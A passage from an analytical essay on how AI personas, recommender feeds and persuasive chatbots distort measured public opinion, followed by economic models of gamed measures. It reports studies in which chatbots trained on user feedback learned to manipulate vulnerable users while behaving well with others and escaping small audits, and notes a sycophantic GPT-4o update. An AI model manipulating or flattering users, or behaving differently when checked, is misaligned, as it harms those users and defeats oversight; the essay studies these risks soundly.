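| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The best detector's 71.6% is optimistic, because a defender would rarely have labelled examples from an attacker's private model. Without such examples, no ready-made detector got more than 61% right on any of the fine-tuned models. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites one earlier test in which bot detection exceeded 98% and another in which up to 29.6% of AI-driven bots escaped detection. Such figures mean little unless we know how much of the target model's output the detector was trained on.

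Suppose each account in the forum example writes one post, and the detector's 71.6% accuracy holds equally for real and fake posts. It would flag about 215 of the 300 fake accounts, but also 284 of the 1,000 real ones. Most of the flagged accounts would belong to real people, so a platform could not fairly ban them on this evidence.

The same detector could still help a researcher who only wants to know which side is larger. Ignoring every flagged account would leave about 430 opponents and 372 supporters, revealing the true majority again. With GPTZero's 49.4%, ignoring flagged accounts would be like discarding half of all accounts at random, and the false majority would remain.

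These experiments used short posts in English. Dawkins and colleagues expect detectors to do better with longer posts, and recommend also looking at account details and groups of accounts that act together.

### Agreement, dissent and teamwork in simulations

AI personas must do more than write convincing sentences to pass as a crowd of real people. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could take either side in a political forum. They used 2016 Reddit threads from two communities, one for supporters of Donald Trump and one for supporters of Hillary Clinton. They removed the last comment from a thread and had GPT-4 write a replacement in the voice of a particular user.

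More than half of the model's comments backed the community's candidate when it was given the invented history of a committed supporter, but fewer than 30% opposed the candidate when it was given that of a committed opponent. When the model imitated real users, its comments almost never opposed the candidate, even though 11% of those users in the Clinton community and 22% in the Trump community had a history of doing so.

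GPT-4 also classified the comments, so a bias in how it recognises dissent would affect the results. If the pattern is real, it probably comes from training that rewards agreeable answers, and an operator could reduce it with fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, a model like GPT-4 would be better at adding to the praise in a friendly forum than at faking opposition in a hostile one. Cirulli and colleagues could not easily tell the artificial comments from real ones by reading samples, but the two were clearly separate when software converted them into numbers that represent their meaning.

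Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, studied whether AI accounts would work as a team. They simulated a small social network of 50 accounts, all run by Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators who had to promote a candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the candidate. The researchers ran each of these settings three times:

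| Measure | Operators know only the goal | Operators also know their teammates | Operators also discuss strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to other operators' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Overlap in what pairs of operators re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates produces almost as much coordination as planning together, even without any guidelines on how to coordinate. But according to their appendix, the prompt that named the teammates contained "explicit instructions for coordination", so some of the increase may come from the model following them. The gains in influence are also weak evidence about real people, because the same model played the audience.

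The simulation is more useful for what it suggests about detection. Even simulated operators who did not know their teammates re-shared the same posts far more often than ordinary users, whose overlap was 0.11. Their posts were also much more alike, with a similarity of about 0.9, compared with 0.6 for ordinary users. Personas whose individual posts look human may therefore still be detectable as a group, at least until whoever runs them tells them to behave less alike.

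### The University of Zurich's undisclosed experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI personas on unsuspecting users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the team posted AI-written comments from dozens of accounts from November 2024 to March 2025. The researchers read the comments before posting them, so the accounts were not fully autonomous.

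The accounts made more than a thousand comments. Some accounts posed as a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (2025). The forum's rules banned bots and required people to disclose AI use. Even so, no user flagged the accounts during the experiment, according to Dataconomy's *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI quiet power to persuade* (2025).

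The experiment is better evidence than a laboratory test that AI personas can pass as people, because nobody had warned the readers to look for them. But a thousand comments over four or five months is fewer than ten a day, so most users would have seen few or none. The experiment also did not test synthetic consensus, because the accounts argued with individual posters and did not try to fake a majority. An unpublished draft included a striking claim about how persuasive the comments were, but that is a separate question from whether anyone recognised them as AI-written.

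The forum's moderators called the study psychological manipulation, and Reddit threatened legal action. A university spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that a faculty ethics committee had reviewed the wider research project the year before. The university stood by its approval but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university also promised to investigate, and the researchers decided not to publish their results, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

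The people in the forum had a right not to be experimented on, and the moderators were right to object. But without a published paper, outsiders can't check the data from one of the few tests of AI personas in a real debate. Meanwhile, operators who run such personas for money or for a government do so without ethics review.

### Campaigns of 2025 and 2026 and their reach

OpenAI can see some covert campaigns because their operators use ChatGPT. In October 2026, its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two, one from Russia and one from Iran. Other evidence comes from journalists and from X (formerly Twitter).

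| Campaign | Main method | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| Russian, "Dark Clark" | A fake research centre with real employees, and impersonation of officials | Politicians in several countries commented; OpenAI rated its impact 5 out of 6 |
| Iranian, "Bogus Bylines" | Seven invented journalists, plus batches of political comments | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets; little engagement with the comments |
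| Russian-linked, "Matryoshka" | AI-made videos and fake newspaper pages on X | Up to 200,000 apparent views in an hour, but hardly any likes or reposts |
| Chinese accounts on X | A network of 200,000 accounts, about 200 of which opposed AI and data centres | Thousands of followers |

The Russian campaign had the most impact and relied least on AI personas. Its operators posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news report about one event led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence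 campaigns* (2026).

A company for hire appears to have run the Iranian campaign. Its operators sent articles to real publications under the names of invented journalists. Most of the articles were about the war between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found that planting stories in established media reached more people than posting from fake social media accounts.

The operators' internal reports exaggerated their success through misleading calculations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. Russian operators also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. They were deceiving their superiors much as Chinese local officials deceived Beijing about growth. Claims of influence in leaked documents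 from such a campaign are therefore not reliable measurements.

Matryoshka also falsified view counts, a public measure of reach. Bloomberg analysed 130 of its videos and fake newspaper pages from the weeks before the 2026 US midterm elections. One video with a false accusation against Senator Amy Klobuchar had 155,300 views, two likes and no reposts, according to UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats*. View counts on such posts jumped within an hour and then stopped rising, whereas real audiences usually grow and fade more gradually. Many of the accounts had been inactive for years, and one with 35 followers had previously posted only in Japanese, according to Deschide.md's *Operațiunea Matrioșka și armata de boți a lui Putin*.

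The campaign that made headlines was smaller than the Chinese network's total number of accounts suggests. X identified 200,000 accounts, but only about one in a thousand posted the anti-AI content, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. Bots also aren't necessarily AI personas, since simple software can repost messages that people wrote.

### What low engagement proves

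Sceptics can point out that the Iranian comments attracted little engagement and that most Matryoshka posts failed to spread. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but considers it an open question whether they influence public opinion.

The sceptics are probably right about the campaigns we know of, but investigators find careless campaigns more easily. OpenAI can't see operators who run an open-source model on their own computers, as the groups in The New York Times's investigation did. Personas that chat about football for a year before mentioning politics might also attract more engagement than accounts that only post slogans. Nobody can estimate the influence of undetected campaigns from the failures of detected ones, although the sceptics can fairly reply that an undetected campaign isn't evidence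 of influence either.

Fake posts can also distort an indicator when nobody engages with them. A company that sells reports on public opinion may count a fake post that nobody liked and that persuaded nobody. If a minister's office orders a count of posts about the new law, the 300 fake accounts in the forum example would mislead the minister even if no human ever read their posts. Weighting each post by its likes or views would reduce the problem, as long as the operator can't buy those too. Matryoshka shows that views, at least, are easy to fake.

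### Detecting coordination instead of AI writing

A single post reveals little, so researchers look for groups of accounts that behave too much alike. This also catches human writers under common control, who distort a count just as much as software does.

*Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) combines four signs of coordination into one score: a narrow vocabulary, bursts of posts, repeated phrases, and messages with similar meanings. The study used 353,223 messages from six Telegram channels and nine Reddit communities, covering wars and diplomacy between 2023 and 2026. Intel Slava, a pro-Russian channel, had the highest score in four of the six events studied.

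Such a score can easily fail. Another pro-Russian channel, Rybar, ranked last in all six events, even though its messages were the most alike in meaning. Rybar writes in Russian, so it shared almost no phrases with the English-language channels. Antonakaki and Ioannidis take this as proof that no single sign is enough. The result also suggests that their combined score partly measures which language a channel uses. Their method doesn't test whether AI wrote the messages, and a channel with one editor may repeat itself for innocent reasons.

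Real movements look coordinated too. After a police shooting or a sudden tax rise, thousands of people may post the same slogan within an hour because they are angry about the same thing. Schroeder and colleagues admit that such bursts are hard to tell from a swarm, and that operators could train their personas to imitate a genuine movement. False alarms would also help a government that wants to dismiss its critics as bots.

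Evidence from outside the posts is often better for identifying fake accounts. X's location labels revealed that some of the supposedly Western journalists' accounts were based in Iran, and the Russian operators exposed themselves by writing their reports in ChatGPT. Platforms hold the most evidence of this kind, such as the devices and internet addresses people log in from. But fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money, so platforms have a reason not to search for them thoroughly. Schroeder and colleagues propose independent audits and a network of researchers and civic groups that would publish verified reports of incidents.

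### Proving that each account belongs to a person

Platforms could also ask users to prove that they are people, instead of trying to recognise fakes. These "proof of personhood" schemes aim to limit each person to one account, or at most a few. The simplest version requires a passport or a face scan, which links everything a person writes to their identity. Schroeder and colleagues warn that this endangers dissidents and whistleblowers, that biometric data creates privacy risks, and that millions of people online have no identity documents.

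Cryptography can separate the proof from the name. One possible design works like this:

1. An issuer checks once that someone is a real person and has not already received a credential.
2. The issuer signs a digital credential without seeing its contents, so it can't recognise that credential later.
3. When she joins a forum, her phone proves that she holds a valid credential and uses it to calculate a pseudonym for that forum only.
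4. If she tries to open another account there, her phone produces the same pseudonym, and the forum refuses.

The forum never learns her name, and the issuer never learns which forum she joined. The operator in the earlier example would now need credentials from 300 real people. He could still rent or steal them, or find 300 people willing to let his software post on their behalf. If each person charged $20, the false majority would cost $6,000, which a company or government could easily afford. At that price, the American broadband industry's budget for fake comments would have bought 210,000 credentials, enough to dominate most debates.

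Proof of personhood also depends on an honest issuer. A government that issues the credentials can create any number of imaginary citizens who would all pass the check. It could also refuse credentials to its opponents. Even if the cryptography protects everyone perfectly, people who fear the police won't speak freely unless they believe it does. Requiring them to visit an identity office may therefore increase preference falsification.

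A forum could make verification optional and publish separate counts for verified and unverified accounts. Anonymous critics could then keep speaking, and an operator of AI personas could not inflate the verified count without credentials. But officials could treat the verified count as the only real measure of public opinion, even though it would leave out the people most afraid of them.

### What a count of posts can still support

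Even without identifying any fake accounts, a researcher can work out how wrong a count could be. If s is the visible share of accounts on one side and f is the largest share of all accounts that could be fake, then:

lowest possible true share = (s − f) / (1 − f)

highest possible true share = s / (1 − f), up to 100%

The lowest value applies if all the fakes support that side, and the highest applies if they all oppose it. In the forum example, 700 of 1,300 accounts, or 53.8%, appear to support the law. The table compares this example with a more one-sided debate.

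| Largest possible share of fakes | True support if 53.8% appear to support | True support if 90% appear to support |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% to 57% | 89% to 95% |
| 10% | 49% to 60% | 89% to 100% |
| 23% | 40% to 70% | 87% to 100% |

A narrow majority is uncertain once fakes could make up about 8% of accounts, while a very one-sided result holds even if almost a quarter could be fake. It is hard to justify a value for f, the possible share of fakes, because software identifies fine-tuned personas poorly. These ranges also describe only the people who post. Even without any fakes, their views may differ from everyone else's, as the views in the original comments on net neutrality did.

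A view can also seem to gain support over time only because an operator has opened more accounts. Following a fixed set of accounts that were active before the dispute would exclude new personas. These accounts need a continuous history of believable activity, since Matryoshka used old accounts that had been silent for years. The method becomes less reliable as operators learn to prepare personas in advance, and it leaves out real people who join later.

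Researchers outside the platforms often can't get the data to study any of this. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that Reddit's public search doesn't reliably return posts older than about six months. It returned nothing for four of their six events, so they relied on Telegram alone for those. They left out X because it restricts access.

Posts remain useful for questions that don't depend on how many people wrote them. They can show which arguments are circulating, or alert a health ministry to a possible side effect to investigate. They can also show that people are able to criticize something openly, if the critics are known to be real, use their own names, and keep their jobs and their freedom. To find out how many others agree, a researcher could survey a random sample and ask respondents for permission to read their posts. That costs more than downloading a million posts, but she would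 know whom she was counting, and she could compare what people say in public with what they tell her in confidence.

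## Feeds and chatbots that change the opinions later measured

A survey of a random sample can measure what people think without showing how they came to think it. Suppose a poll finds that support for a new tax fell from 60% to 40% in a year. Every respondent is real, nobody is afraid to answer, and the pollster makes no mistakes. People may have learned more about the tax and reconsidered, or the owner of a popular news feed may have spent the year hiding posts that defended it. The poll would give the same figure either way, and a list experiment or an honest election would confirm it, because people aren't hiding their opinions.

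A feed that changes opinions by showing people good evidence isn't distorting anything. Influence is suspicious when someone conceals it, or when it works only because people can't see what they are missing.

### How a system can gain by changing its users

A feed can change people's preferences even if nobody intends it to. Recommender systems are programs that choose which posts, articles or videos each user sees, and developers train them on users' responses. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system scored on how well it predicts clicks can score higher either because its predictions improve or because its users become easier to predict.

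Suppose half of a site's readers have varied tastes, and the system predicts their clicks correctly 60% of the time. The other half read only angry political articles, and the system predicts their clicks correctly 90% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 75%. If the varied readers start to behave like the others, or leave, accuracy rises to 90% even though the system has not become better at predicting either kind of reader.

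Krueger and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated news site. They trained some recommenders in the ordinary way and others in groups of 20, regularly replacing the worst performers with copies of the best. This selection favours recommenders whose earlier choices happened to make their readers predictable, even if none of them plans ahead. The selected recommenders became accurate sooner, and their readers' interests changed faster and further. Some of this drift follows from the researchers' assumption that seeing an article always increases interest in its subject, but the experiment shows that changing the training method made the drift larger.

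*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes another simulation, in which users adapted their preferences to what they expected the system to offer. The scores below show how well the items users chose matched their preferences at the time, and how well the same items would have matched the preferences they started with.

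| Goal in training | Match with current preferences | Match with original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

A company that looked only at engagement would choose the second system, whose users ended up with things that would not have interested them at the start. The penalty compares users' preferences with their original ones and with those they would have developed from a random feed, which Carroll and colleagues use as a rough substitute for having no recommender. They designed the simulation so that shifting preferences would increase engagement, and wrote that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders shift preferences in practice.

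Chatbots trained on users' approval can go wrong in a similar way. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), which also used simulated users, found that language models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate users who were vulnerable to it. This happened even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, and the models behaved properly with everyone else. If 2% of users are vulnerable, an auditor who tests such a model with 50 random users has a 36% chance of including none of them.

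### Experiments with social media feeds

Two experiments on X used real people. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 Americans who installed a browser extension during the 2024 election campaign. The extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. For a week, it moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. The researchers reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

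People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale than a comparison group with an unchanged feed. Those who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with about three years of change in American attitudes, but both margins of error nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the effects last.

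*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own feed. In summer 2023 the researchers paid 4,965 American users to spend seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from accounts a person follows. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the political range to about the 55th percentile. Among those who switched, 25% called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

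Switching the algorithm off had no such effect. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram also found that political attitudes didn't change when users lost the algorithmic feed, which suggested that algorithms were harmless. Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them and seeing their posts after it was switched off. The algorithm's influence would then continue without it, though the study was too short to show for how long. The two groups may also differ in how they react to a change of feed, because only 24% of users had chosen the chronological feed themselves.

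The browser extension changed hostility between the parties, but X's algorithm had no detectable effect on it. These results are compatible because the extension targeted hostile posts, whereas X's algorithm changed many kinds of content at once.

### Experiments with chatbots and writing assistants

Conversations with chatbots have produced larger shifts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. The leading models moved people by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. Adapting the message to the individual added less than one point. Telling the model to pack the conversation with facts and evidence worked much better. With that instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per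 conversation, too many to verify while chatting. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The experiment on moral judgments in the first section also found a lasting effect, though its follow-up came after only 14 days.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that, in experiments with 6,923 people, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for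 a charity, so its influence extends beyond survey answers.

These figures measure how strongly people agree, not how many agree, and they come from paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, so they don't show that a chatbot could cut a whole country's support for something from 60% to 40%. If a third of voters had one such conversation and 40% of a ten-point effect lasted, average agreement would move by about 1.3 points. That could decide a close referendum, but it is far from a 20-point change in support. Nobody knows whether daily use over years would have a larger effect, or whether rival chatbots would cancel each other out.

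A writing assistant can influence people who never asked for its opinion. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Participants whose assistant suggested text favouring one side wrote more in favour of that side, and were more likely to express its view in a survey afterwards. Most did not notice the bias. Such an assistant can distort both posts and survey answers, since each appears to be the person's independent opinion. The survey followed immediately, so the experiment can't show how long the change lasted.

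### Owners' intentions, side effects and an AI's own aims

The owner of a feed or chatbot may steer opinion deliberately. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, is a public example of people changing what a chatbot says about politics. In May 2025 Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about other things. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person.

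That July, Grok named polarisation fuelled by misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised and promised to fix the answer, and the next day Grok named low birth rates instead, according to The New York Times. The newspaper also put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July, updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third.

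The July episode is good evidence of an owner's intent, because Musk announced it. The May episode shows that somebody with access to the instructions can redirect a chatbot overnight, but xAI is the only source for the claim that its management had not approved the change. Neither episode shows that Grok's users changed their minds. People noticed both changes because they were clumsy or public, and a slight change in what a chatbot emphasizes about one tax would be much harder to notice.

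A political lean can also be a side effect of training. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023, after Musk bought the company, but Gauthier and colleagues cite research showing that Twitter's first feed algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological one. A system that promotes popular posts may help whichever side writes more of them, so the lean alone does not prove that anyone intended it.

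In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. This real-world case supports the concern behind the simulations, although OpenAI did not measure whether the flattery changed anyone's political views.

The evidence is weakest for an AI system that steers the public towards an aim of its own. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as a danger, but in their experiments people chose which view the AI should promote. The experiments show that such a system would have an effective means of persuasion, but not whether any system has such an aim. In the simulated recommenders, selection for accuracy was enough to produce the drift without one.

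If someone deliberately used a feed or chatbot to steer opinions, investigators may find instructions, messages or employees who objected. When the change in opinions was a side effect, there is no order to find, so investigators have to measure what happened to users.

### When one system both shapes and measures opinion

A recommender uses clicks to measure what people want, and what it shows them affects what they will want next. Even if it changed a user's tastes completely, its records would show a satisfied user.

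Chatbots can now both shape the opinions people state and record them. In December 2025 Anthropic published findings from interviews in which its chatbot Claude asked 1,250 professionals about their use of AI. Such interviews are cheap, and people may tell a machine things they would not tell a stranger. But many respondents may already use the same chatbot every day for advice, and the company that owns it has a stake in some of the answers.

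An AI model that surveys people's opinions could distort the results in two ways. It might ask leading questions, which a separate pollster could detect because her results would differ. It might also have changed people's views in earlier conversations, and then the pollster would get the same results and appear to confirm them. Keeping the pollster independent of the AI company solves only the first problem.

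### What could reveal steering

The most direct way to test whether a feed changed opinions is to keep a random group of people unexposed. Suppose the owner of the news feed had left a random 5% of users on the old version. If support for the tax fell from 60% to 58% among them and from 60% to 40% among the other users, the new feed caused 18 points of the 20-point fall, and something else caused the other two. This comparison measures the feed's effect on opinions, but someone still has to judge whether the feed informed or misled people.

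To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in support as small as two percentage points, researchers would need about 9,800 people in each group. They also have to set the groups up early, since the X experiment suggests that switching an algorithm off later doesn't undo its influence. Unexposed people also talk to exposed ones, which shrinks the difference between the groups. *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026) found in a simulation that a few manipulators could polarise a whole network.

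With the browser extension, researchers can run such tests without a platform's permission. But participants had to use X in a browser with the extension installed, and the researchers could add only posts that had appeared in other participants' feeds. Platforms can run the same test on millions of people, and many routinely do so to measure engagement.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request some of this information. They can seek internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU if they are studying risks such as harm to elections or public debate. The detailed rules, which took effect in October 2025, include the results of platforms' own tests of new features as an example of data researchers can request. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers'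 access to public data.

Even with access to a platform's data, researchers can't compare users with an unexposed group if the platform never kept one. Internal records show what people saw and clicked, so researchers would have to combine them with surveys to learn what people thought. Whether the rules cover a chatbot depends on how the Commission classifies it.

Deliberative polls test whether people keep their opinions after learning more about an issue. The organisers survey a random sample, give participants balanced briefing material and several days to question experts and each other, and then ask the same questions again. In 2019 more than 500 American voters did this over a long weekend in Dallas, and Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals.

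If support for the tax rose from 40% to 57% at such an event, the participants had probably been missing arguments in its favour. That alone wouldn't show that the feed had hidden them, because the tax might be hard to understand or the briefing might be slanted. Inviting people from the unexposed group as well would help. If that group began at 58% and both groups ended near 57%, the feed had probably affected mainly what people knew. If the groups stayed far apart, the feed may have changed something that a weekend of information can't easily reverse, such as whom people trust.

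## Formal models of when a manipulated measure stays informative

Argentine households could correct the false inflation rate by adding about ten points, but nobody could similarly correct the count of comments on net neutrality, even after it became clear that most were fake. Economic models help explain the difference. In most of them, observers know that someone has a reason to distort the data, and economists work out how much the observers can still learn from it.

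### When everyone inflates by the same amount

Bengt Holmström's model of managers' careers describes an employer who judges a manager's ability by her results. The results also depend on luck and on whatever extra she does to look good. In general terms:

measure = truth + inflation + noise

The employer can't see the inflation. But he knows what the manager gains from better results and what it costs her to produce them, so he can work out how much she will inflate and subtract it:

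measure − expected inflation = truth + noise

This is exactly what he would have seen if she had not inflated at all. If her true score is 50 and he expects ten points of inflation, she reports 60 and he reads it as 50. She can't profitably stop, because he would read an honest 50 as 40. Economists call this signal-jamming. Everyone pays for the inflation and nobody believes it. (In Holmström's setting the inflation may at least be useful work.)

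The result depends on strong assumptions. The manager knows no more about her ability than the employer does, so managers in the same position all inflate by the same amount. Ability and luck are both normally distributed. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some errors in Holmström's mathematics and finds that the results are qualitatively unchanged.

Argentina fits the model fairly well. In the 2012 experiment, an official figure of 20% had nearly the same effect on people's answers as a private estimate of 30%. People who read that the official rate was 30% put actual inflation at 42% on average, so a statistics office that quietly began to publish accurate figures would have made people overestimate inflation. An office that wants people to believe its corrected figures has to announce the change and show how it now produces them.

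A correction based on expected exaggeration is too small if the exaggeration increases, as it did in China's growth figures. After 2008, local governments exaggerated more, but the national statistics bureau kept subtracting about the same amount from their figures.

### When some actors are better at gaming than others

In *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), actors differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can do more than that. Observers see only the total, so they can't tell whether a high one reflects a high natural action or high gaming ability.

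A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose raising the measure by an amount a brings an actor a benefit of s × a, where s is the stakes, and costs her a²/(2g), where g is her gaming ability. Her best choice is a = s × g, which gives:

measure = truth + stakes × gaming ability + noise

Observers can still subtract the average inflation, as in Holmström's model, but they can't subtract the differences between actors. To put numbers on this, suppose that the three parts are independent of each other and that truth has a variance of 4, gaming ability 1 and noise 1. (Variance measures how widely values spread, and its square root is the standard deviation.) The stakes multiply gaming ability, so they enter the variance squared:

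share of variance due to truth = 4 / (4 + stakes² + 1)

| Stakes | Share due to truth | Share due to gaming ability | Best estimate of truth when the measure is 5 above average | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 4.0 above average | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 3.3 above average | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 2.2 above average | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.7 above average | 1.9 |

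Without any measure, the typical error would be 2.0, so at stakes of 5 the measure is almost useless for estimating the truth. It is now a good measure of gaming ability. Frankel and Kartik reach the same conclusion in their more general model, where raising the stakes makes the measure more informative about gaming ability and less informative about natural actions.

Larger samples hardly help. At stakes of 5, removing all the noise would raise the share due to truth only from 0.13 to 0.14. If researchers could find out how good each actor is at gaming and correct for it, the share would return to 0.80.

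High stakes do little damage when nobody can game the measure much. If the spread in gaming ability were a tenth as large, the share due to truth at stakes of 5 would be 0.76. This may be why the American cost-of-living index, which Campbell named as an exception to his law, stayed reliable even though important decisions depended on it.

The same arithmetic applies to a single actor whose distortion changes over time. If a government always subtracts ten points from a figure, people who know this lose no information. If it adds and subtracts unpredictable amounts that average zero, with a standard deviation of 2, they lose as much information as they would at stakes of 2. Argentina's fairly steady bias was therefore easier to correct for than a smaller but erratic one might have been.

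The net neutrality comments are close to an extreme case of muddled information. The number of comments on each side depended mainly on who had a few million dollars or some programming skill, which had little to do with how many people agreed with that side.

Chinese air-pollution readings fit the general idea but violate the assumption that true values and gaming ability are independent. Before automation, cities with dirtier air under-reported more, so gaming hid the differences the readings were meant to reveal. In the worst case, where gaming ability rises perfectly in step with pollution, stakes of 2 would cancel out every real difference between cities and leave only noise. If the cleanest cities had been the best at gaming, higher stakes would have made the ranking clearer.

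Frankel and Kartik also find that showing the actions to more observers can leave the existing observers less informed. If a ministry publishes its internal ranking of cities, mayors have a reason to impress investors and journalists too, and the ministry may then learn less from the ranking. This is a drawback of transparency, though publication also lets outsiders compare the figures with their own.

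### Giving gameable data less weight

An actor gains less from a high reading if the people who use the measure give it less weight. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that a decision-maker should therefore commit in advance to giving such data less weight than their quality seems to justify.

The same variances can illustrate this. Suppose a decision-maker estimates the truth by multiplying the measure's distance from its average by a weight w, and that the stakes are 5 × w. Her average squared error is then:

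error = 4 × (1 − w)² + w² + 25 × w⁴

The three terms come from underusing the truth, from noise and from gaming.

| What the decision-maker does | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the measure | 0 | 4.00 |
| Keeps the weight that was right before anyone gamed | 0.80 | 11.04 |
| Keeps adjusting until the weight suits the data it produces | 0.42 | 2.31 |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.35 | 2.19 |

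By far the worst mistake is to keep trusting the measure as if nobody had reacted. Committing to a weight in advance gains only about 5% here, and the gain is hard to keep. At a weight of 0.35 actors game less, so the data improve and the best weight for them, once they arrive, is 0.49. The decision-maker will be tempted to use that weight, and actors who expect her to give in will game more from the start. In *Improving Information*, their slides on the model, Frankel and Kartik describe the committed rule as best before the data arrive but perhaps not afterwards. A law or a published formula could help her stick to the lower weight.

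This remedy reduces gaming only if the decision-maker who gives the measure less weight is also its main audience. In the net neutrality case, the FCC didn't have to follow the majority of comments, so the count officially had little weight, but the broadband industry still paid for millions of comments to make the repeal look popular.

### When the actor designs the measure

An actor that chooses what to measure can also gain without falsifying anything. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, calculate how much, using the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both believe that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He may choose which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but he must by law report the full result.

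If he ran a perfect investigation, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. If he ran none, she would convict nobody. He does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | Convicts all 60 |
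| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | Acquits all 40 |

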